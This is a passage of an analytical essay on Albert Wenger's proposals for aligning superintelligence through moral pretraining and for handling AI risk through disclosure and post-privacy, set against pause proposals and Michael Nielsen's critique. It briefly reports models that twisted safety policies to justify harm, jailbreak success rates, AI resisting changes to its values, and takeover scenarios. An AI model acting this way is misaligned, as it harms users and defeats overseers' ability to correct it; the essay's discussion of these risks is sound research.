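A toy experiment by the same researchers suggests why explanations help. They fine-tuned two models on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on text saying that these preferences came from valuing affordability, and the other on text saying that they came from valuing American things. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. So a text about reasons can change what a model learns from the same later fine-tuning, which is close to what Wenger hoped moral reasoning would do.

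### What came of the promised initiative

In his November 2023 Continuations post, Wenger wrote that creating an AGI with "deep inner alignment with humanity" was extremely hard but possible, and promised posts on an initiative in this direction. The closest match is a later pair of posts, though he doesn't present them as fulfilling that promise. The second cites 2025 research on metadata, so they came well over a year afterwards.

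In *Inner Alignment through Values-Based Pretraining*, he drops the idea of training on moral texts first and instead proposes labelling all the pretraining text. Text in which people use knowledge to exploit or subjugate others would be labelled bad, and text in which they use it to help others flourish would be labelled good. He calls this a "strikingly simple" answer to the question of whose values to use. He and Gigi offer Eutopia grants for credible projects of this kind.

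*More Thoughts on Values in Pretraining* explains how this could work at scale. A large, expensive model would label thousands of texts from strongly negative to strongly positive, and people would check a sample. A much smaller model would learn from these labels and apply them to everything else. Models learn connections partly from what appears close together, so Wenger expects labels next to the relevant passages to tie knowledge to moral judgement. Developers could then draw on that connection by instructing the finished system to use its great power responsibly. He suggests a cheap trial in which a small model would be trained on stories labelled as funny or frightening and then told to avoid frightening ones. The trial would test whether this model is harder to get to tell them than an identical model trained without labels.

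This improves on the 2023 plan because the moral comment accompanies each text, so early lessons no longer have to be retained through everything that follows. It also has a precedent in the control sequences that Korbak and colleagues used in 2023, which OpenAI mentions. These are short tags that mark what kind of text a model is reading.

The closest test is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, in which researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and added moral reflections to 10% of the documents. When the reflections were included from the start, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded 1.7% of the time, 63% less often than with ordinary text (an implied baseline of about 4.6%). *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives a reason to prefer commenting on text to censoring it: a model can combine entirely safe material into unsafe behaviour. Its researchers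 therefore regularly insert safety reflections into the text. These results are encouraging for Wenger, but resisting tricks is very different from a superintelligence choosing good goals.

His labels also require a decision about whose values count, because someone has to write the examples that determine how texts are labeled. Wenger would presumably call a manual on running a large chicken farm efficiently exploitation, while a model that had absorbed common attitudes might label it as neutral advice about food.

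### Claude's constitution

Wenger's picture of a company that trains on the web and then applies RLHF was already incomplete in 2023. The year before, Anthropic had published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. The company has since published a constitution for its model Claude. According to the Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution*, the document is 84 pages long and aims for Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent".

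That is much closer to moral education than to occasional scolding. Li and colleagues contrast the constitution, which emphasises judgement, with OpenAI's equivalent document, which emphasises clear rules. They also tested the two approaches. Models trained on bare rules sometimes twisted their safety policies to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules and to 2% when they explained the values behind the existing ones. Both changes made the models behave better overall.

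Wenger's complaint about timing has held up better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that developers filtered personal data and sexual content out of the pretraining text but taught the model its principles after pretraining. They trained a separate safety model from the pretrained one, then trained the final model to learn from both the safety model and a more capable teacher. Companies now pay attention to what goes into pretraining, but filtering only removes material, and Wenger wants values added at that stage.

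### Values based on knowledge

The content of the corpus would come from Wenger's humanism. In his early Continuations post on superintelligence, he defines knowledge as the science, philosophy, art, music and other work that people have recorded to share across time and space. He thinks the existence and power of knowledge give humanism an objective basis. Knowledge improves through criticism, so people should protect critical inquiry. It also gives people power, and therefore responsibility. He writes that humans have to help dolphins, and not the other way round, because humans have the knowledge.

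David Hume argued that no statement about what is the case can establish what anyone ought to do. In *Philosophy Mondays From Is to Ought Toward a Universal Moral Core*, Wenger agrees that attempts to find morality in particular neurons are doomed, but maintains that we can identify "some potent 'oughts'". He then develops a moral core around knowledge in a series of Continuations posts, which he drafted and then revised with suggestions from Claude. Knowledge needs resources, and it stops growing in an absorbing state, which is one that cannot be escaped, such as extinction.

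These points give anyone who wants knowledge to grow a good reason to avoid extinction. They don't show that everyone ought to want it to grow, and Hume's objection applies to that step. The dolphin example has a similar gap. Only humans can help dolphins, but concluding that they should requires a further moral premise. The gap matters for AI because a superintelligence might care deeply about knowledge and decide that it could produce more without people. Responsibility towards weaker beings is what would protect humans, so the core has to include it as a value in its own right.

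### Universal values and ValuesLab

Wenger wants values that all humans and all AI systems could and should embrace. In a 2025 post, he admits that earlier versions of universalism left out women and slaves, but he says this was because they weren't universal enough. If all values are equally valid, he argues, nobody can pick better ones, so moral progress is impossible. He thinks that was tolerable when technologies had mostly local effects, but not now that they have global ones. He rejects moral pluralism as a middle way, calling such compromises "really just relativism in disguise".

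A reply comes from ValuesLab at Columbia University, which he and Gigi support. The philosophers Katja Maria Vogt and Jens Haas founded the lab, and Vogt leads it. It brings philosophers and computer scientists together to work on values and AI, including values related to truth and careful thinking, and treats both its questions and its answers as work in progress. In *AI and Value Alignment*, a set of lecture slides for the lab, Vogt (2025) describes relativism as roughly the view that all beliefs are true, which leads to contradictions. A pluralist, in her account, rejects some outlooks as pernicious and accepts several others as fine. For example, a pluralist can say that slavery is wrong everywhere and also that Confucians and liberals can both live well.

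Wenger could answer that the ban on slavery is then a universal value. He would be right, but this makes pluralism compatible with his position. His argument requires only that some values are universal, and he wants a small core of them. A pluralist can accept that core and disagree with him only about its size.

Pluralism also leaves room for moral progress. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) describes a "moral graph", built by asking people which values are wiser in particular situations. When people broadly agree that one value is wiser than another, the graph links the two, and an algorithm like the one Google used to rank web pages finds the values that should guide a model in each context. People can therefore replace worse values with better ones without imposing the same set on everyone. Wenger might object that a prejudiced population could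 produce a prejudiced graph.

Vogt raises a harder problem for Wenger, that an AI might lock in the values of a given moment. If developers in 1800 had built a system with values that nobody could easily remove, it might still be defending slavery. Wenger's core includes critical inquiry, which would help if the system could apply it to the core itself, but then it might also reason its way out of protecting humans. In related work, Owen Terry, a student at ValuesLab, is developing an index of how far AI models cooperate with attempts to change their values, according to the lab's *Student Research Fellowship at the Intersection of AI, Values, and Philosophy*.

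### Learning from human conduct

Wenger thinks a superintelligence will also learn from what people do. If humans mistreat less powerful species, it may conclude that the powerful are entitled to mistreat the weak. Wenger eats meat and includes himself in this criticism, and he hopes that lab-grown meat and plant-based substitutes will help. He worries even more about how humans treat one another, because a machine that learned to discriminate based on biological differences could discriminate against all humans.

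Wenger extends the same concern to neohumans. Since he counts any machine that can create and use knowledge as human, he concludes it should have human rights. In the early post, he argued that such a machine wouldn't need emotions to qualify, because people vary widely in how they handle emotions and some are psychopaths. In World After Capital's *Conclusion*, he leaves open whether it would need emotions or consciousness.

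He was right to become less certain. Newborn babies can't create knowledge, yet they have rights, and Wenger himself thinks animals deserve care although they lack knowledge in his sense. So something else must matter too, and the ability to suffer is an obvious candidate. If a machine could do brilliant science but feel nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could mistreat it. His case for rights is also in tension with his plan for alignment, since he would deliberately give these new humans values they couldn't easily abandon. Parents also try to instill lasting values, but their children can usually rebel.

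Even a perfect example might not be enough, because a superintelligence could understand human values without adopting them, as a con artist understands what victims value. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand what its makers had meant. One participant in a discussion of *Varieties of Doom* points out that this concerns the finished system, not the AI early in its training, when its understanding could still help developers set its goals. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* notes that language models already have detailed models of human values, so developers can refer to those values long before a system becomes superintelligent. That makes Wenger's project more practical than it would have seemed in 2014, though developers would still have to get the system to adopt the values it understands.

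In the email-agent experiment, Li and colleagues found that reading about the specification and fine-tuning on examples worked far better together than either did alone. This suggests that a model needs practice as well as understanding, so a moral corpus would probably still depend on the later stage of training that Wenger compared to scolding a child.

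## His case against a ban and what he would do instead

In spring 2023 Wenger rejected the two best-known proposals for pausing or stopping AI development. His brief summaries of both are slightly inaccurate.

### What the letter and the article asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

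Wenger calls the letter a petition for a six-month "research moratorium", which overstates what it asks for. The letter explicitly does not call for a pause on AI development in general, and it asks researchers to keep working to make existing systems safer and more accurate.

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* on 29 March, he wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. He thought participating states should be willing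 to destroy a cluster built by a country outside the agreement by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Wenger says Yudkowsky wants to end all the work and threaten anyone who carries on "with destruction". This is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal, but it leaves out the multinational agreements he wants first, and the airstrikes he describes are aimed at data centres.

### Could the world agree to stop?

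Wenger's first objection is that humanity has shown "no ability to globally coordinate" on other existential threats, including much more obvious ones. Nuclear weapons are his best evidence. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that they might annihilate each other. Yet Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of the weapons could also have saved over ten trillion dollars.

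Still, "no ability" is too strong. Bostrom also points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties, and the open letter lists human cloning among the technologies that society has paused. But cloning offers no military advantage. And although keeping the number of nuclear powers down to nine counts as a success, if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that left nine countries free to build one would have failed.

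The argument for an agreement is that it would change each competitor's incentives. A company or country that stops alone gives up its lead, but it could keep that lead if its rivals stopped too and it could check that they had. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers chip tracking, inspections, a deal between the United States and China, and whether resignation is itself part of the danger. The last question is a fair challenge to Wenger, since people who take the risk seriously make an agreement less likely when they call it hopeless.

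Enforcing a ban is harder to defend. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried such a strike on a nuclear power, and nuclear powers are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

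By 2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted help with slowing down. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that about 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google. They wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, because competition keeps any one of them from doing so alone. They weren't asking for an immediate pause.

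The statement mentions work already under way to monitor releases of the most advanced models, but says the world still lacks the means to control the pace of their development. So Wenger has been right so far about what governments can do. Unlike Wenger, who took the lack of coordination as a reason to look for other approaches, the signatories treat it as a problem to work on.

### Government control of computing

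Wenger's second objection is about power. He asks who would want to give governments so much control over core parts of computing, such as shipments of GPUs. In November 2023, shortly after the White House issued an executive order on AI safety, he extended this objection to milder regulation in a post on Continuations. He saw three problems with letting regulated companies carry on:

- It could concentrate market power in a few corporations, which he thinks would be especially harmful because AI will eventually run everything around us.
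- For-profit companies' incentives don't fit easily with safety. He includes OpenAI, which capped its investors' returns but kept raising money at higher valuations.
- Rules for closed models achieve little if anyone can publish an equally capable open one, so regulators would end up suppressing open models too.

He thinks the third problem is the deepest. American courts have treated code as a form of speech, and regulators would have to restrict what programmers may publish. They would also have to control who gets faster chips and new algorithms. Governments imposed similar controls on nuclear bomb research, but that was a narrow field, and AI affects all of computing.

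Yudkowsky's proposal supports this prediction, since he wants the cap on computing power to fall as training algorithms improve. The estimates by Genewein and colleagues show how fast it might have to fall. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. A system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $54,000 in five years. A rule that now affects a handful of giant companies would by then affect small businesses and hobbyists. A ban would presumably slow the improvement in algorithms, but some of it would continue.

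This is a serious problem for an indefinite ban but a much smaller one for a six-month pause, which would end before the rules had to reach ordinary computers. Wenger doesn't distinguish between the two. His argument about open models also assumes that they keep up with the best closed ones. If they lag by a year, rules for the leading companies give everyone else a year to prepare for what is coming. The point about profit seems to me to favour regulation, because if companies won't choose safety on their own, somebody has to make them.

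Wenger concedes that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. He therefore needs a way to keep technology widely available without leaving everyone exposed to whoever wants to do the most harm.

### Giving up privacy

His long-term answer is a post-privacy world, in which most information about people is public by default. Neighbours or anyone else could then discover a weapon in someone's basement before its maker used it. He was arguing for this by 2018, when he gave a talk on it in Berlin straight after Edward Snowden defended privacy.

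Wenger's first premise is that our power to destroy will always grow faster than our power to rebuild. He bases this on entropy, since far more arrangements of matter are useless than useful, which makes breaking things easier than making them. His example in *Informational Freedom*, a chapter of *World After Capital*, is a sandcastle that takes hours to build and one wave to destroy. It still takes twenty years to raise a person, while modern weapons can kill millions in an instant.

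Entropy explains why destruction is easier than creation at any given time, but not why the gap must widen as technology improves, since technology also produces vaccines and better locks. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for such a series and found no strong trend.

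*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) even gives a reason to expect the opposite. In its model, large organisations use the latest science for defence, while dangerous small groups lag some years behind. Faster progress makes people safer in this model because it increases the defenders' advantage. If the lag is 20 years, the defenders have 1.8 times as much science to work with as the attackers when science grows by 3% a year, and 2.7 times as much when it grows by 5%.

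But AI might help small groups catch up. If it gives them a share *x* of what they were missing, the defenders' lead becomes

1 / [*x* + (1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*)^*T*]

where *g* is the growth rate and *T* the lag in years. With *x* at one half, the leads shrink to about 1.3 and 1.5. When *x* reaches 1, the lead is gone no matter how fast science advances. Wenger's basement laboratory is close to that extreme, and the wide access to powerful AI that he favours pushes *x* upwards.

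The balance also varies from one technology to another. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that it varies widely among military technologies and that missiles probably favour the attacker. Biology looks worse for defenders than most fields. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a cure takes much longer to develop and distribute than a disease takes to spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase that advantage.

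So Wenger's "always" is too strong, but his argument would still work if there were just one cheap weapon that nobody could defend against.

### Is there a third choice?

Wenger's second premise is that only draconian government or general openness could protect people from such a weapon. Punishment afterwards is no use if the crime has killed everyone. He also thinks trying to preserve privacy is futile. Encryption can protect an X-ray on its way to a doctor, but once the doctor opens it, a program on the computer could copy it or somebody could photograph the screen. Preventing this would mean locking down every device, so he concludes that people can have strong privacy or open computers, but not both.

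It doesn't follow that they should give up on privacy. A front door that a burglar can break down still keeps most people out.

There are also narrower ways to stop a biological attack. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a machine for it. Governments could run background checks on people in certain laboratories and pay for better air filters and outbreak monitoring. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about defensive technology, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. But it also suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. These systems could look for weapons without making anybody's medical records public, though Wenger would still want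 to know who ran them.

### Who would act on a warning?

The third premise is that openness doesn't require a powerful state. Wenger remembers that in the German village where he grew up, neighbours checked on anyone who hadn't left the house for a day.

That shows that people can notice things without a government. But a person building a weapon, unlike a sick neighbour, doesn't welcome a visit. Somebody would have to recognise what the equipment was for and then break down the door, possibly within hours, and Wenger doesn't say who would do this.

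Bostrom is much more explicit about this. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how the world is governed. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

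For weapons that anyone can make, Bostrom's general solution is preventive policing by states. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which means over 8,000 people worldwide. To show what stopping them could take, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity for officials to review, and they can send the police. He doesn't endorse this system, and he calls the danger of building it "turnkey totalitarianism".

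Wenger hopes to avoid that by letting everyone watch everyone, including the authorities. He cites citizens who used facial recognition to identify police officers who had removed their IDs, and he argues that public tax records make a dictatorship harder to establish because people can see who is profiting. He also wants a universal basic income to help people cope with the consequences of disclosure, such as losing a job. But he calls democracy with humanist values an "essential precondition", and in an earlier draft of *World After Capital* he conceded that a totalitarian state needs very little technology if its citizens spy on each other. Letting everyone watch everyone could enable the same kind of spying.

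His plan also needs the international coordination that he doubts is possible. He writes that the changes would eventually have to happen everywhere that people can freely get powerful technology, and that other places would have to choose draconian control. The weapon could be built in a country that did neither. It's hard to see how the world could manage this if it can't agree to limit a few enormous training runs.

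Wenger's plan also depends on aligned superintelligences to help detect threats, so he would first have to solve alignment, which his moral training is meant to do. If that training failed, an open society would give a hostile superintelligence detailed information about everyone it might try to manipulate.

### What he would do in the meantime

Wenger admits that post-privacy is a long way off. For the short run he proposed these measures in November 2023:

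- **Disclosure of training inputs.** This has gone furthest towards becoming law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, and California passed a law on disclosing training data in 2024.
- **Disclosure of training costs.** The EU act makes developers document the computing power and energy they used, mainly for regulators, but doesn't make them publish the cost.
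- **Disclosure of the models behind a service.** A therapy app, for instance, would have to name the models it uses. The EU act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but they don't have to say which model it is.
- **Mandatory API access.** Neither the EU act nor the California law gives outsiders a general right to use a company's models through an API.
- **A temporary, voluntary moratorium on much larger open models.** This was never meant to be a law, and it didn't happen. Companies such as DeepSeek in China went on to publish much larger ones.

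The case for API access comes from his book, where he proposes requiring large internet services to let people's own software act for them. A driver's program could then compare offers from Uber and Lyft and take the better one. He points out that Britain and the EU already make banks open accounts to other companies' software. For AI, an API also lets the developer keep the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. The rule would have to allow this without giving companies an excuse to exclude competitors.

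The moratorium is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of the open letter eight months earlier. He says he prefers a moratorium to a government ban, but the letter also asked for a voluntary pause first. He thinks his version could succeed because few organisations can afford to train the next generation of open models, though the same was true of the most powerful closed models.

One good reason to treat open models differently is that nobody can recall them once they are public. But stopping only open models would strengthen the companies that sell closed ones, and Wenger's first complaint about mild regulation was that it concentrates market power. Those companies could also still build the superintelligence he fears.

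### Hardening civilisation

In the spring 2023 post on Continuations, Wenger's second remedy, after a benevolent superintelligence, was to prepare humanity for "an alien invasion", his stand-in for existential threats including asteroids, runaway epidemics, nuclear war and the worst outcomes of climate change. He wants to invest more in preventing these threats, for example by detecting asteroids early and deflecting them, and in building a civilisation that can withstand disasters and continue.

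His main example is chip-making. He wants many more places to be able to make chips, ideally in much smaller factories. If a war or an earthquake destroyed one factory, the others could keep supplying chips to hospitals and power grids.

This would help with ordinary disasters and with the accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh describes. I doubt it would help much against a superintelligence, since Wenger assumes that people couldn't stop one. A machine that spreads across many computers may also benefit from having more of them. Small factories everywhere would make an international agreement much harder to enforce, because inspectors can track chips more easily when only a few places make them. Wenger might welcome that, given his fear of government control, but his proposal would weaken one of the few ways of slowing AI down if his other remedies fail.

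### Nielsen's objection to alignment work

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people like Wenger may be making the danger worse. He thinks the basic problem is how much power a superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it, or to the machine itself if nobody did. Such a system might help people find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone. One aligned system might refuse to help, but other people would build systems that would help.

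Alignment also makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular and so helped start the race towards superintelligence. Companies will pay for that kind of safety anyway, he argues, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on what the market neglects, such as better institutions and defences. He judges a project by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

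Such defences can be expensive, as they are for fire. One person can start a deadly fire at no cost, but in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. Society copes with fire, but Nielsen doubts it could cope with a threat a few orders of magnitude more destructive.

Wenger's plan partly passes the test. Disclosure rules and scattered chip factories would take some power away from the largest companies, and post-privacy is a direct response to the kind of weapon Nielsen worries about. Wenger also wanted governments and rich donors to help pay for a benevolent superintelligence, so it wouldn't have to come from a company trying to please its customers.

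But companies could adopt whatever his grants produce. If labelling pretraining text by its moral content made models more trustworthy, it would also make them more profitable, as RLHF did. Wenger's priorities are a problem too. He called a benevolent superintelligence the "first and most important" remedy, but gave hardening civilisation a few paragraphs and said he might write more about it some time. Nielsen would put most of the effort into hardening civilisation, and he thinks a pause or slowdown is among the things worth working on.

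Nielsen's argument is strongest if many groups will be able to build a superintelligence. If the first one could take over before anyone built a second, its values would matter more than almost anything else, and Wenger would be right to put them first. Nielsen accepts that alignment would be a goal in that case, but still expects companies to supply plenty of it. That seems too optimistic to me, because companies have a strong incentive to make a model behave well while customers are using it, but a much weaker one to find out what it would do once nobody could switch it off.
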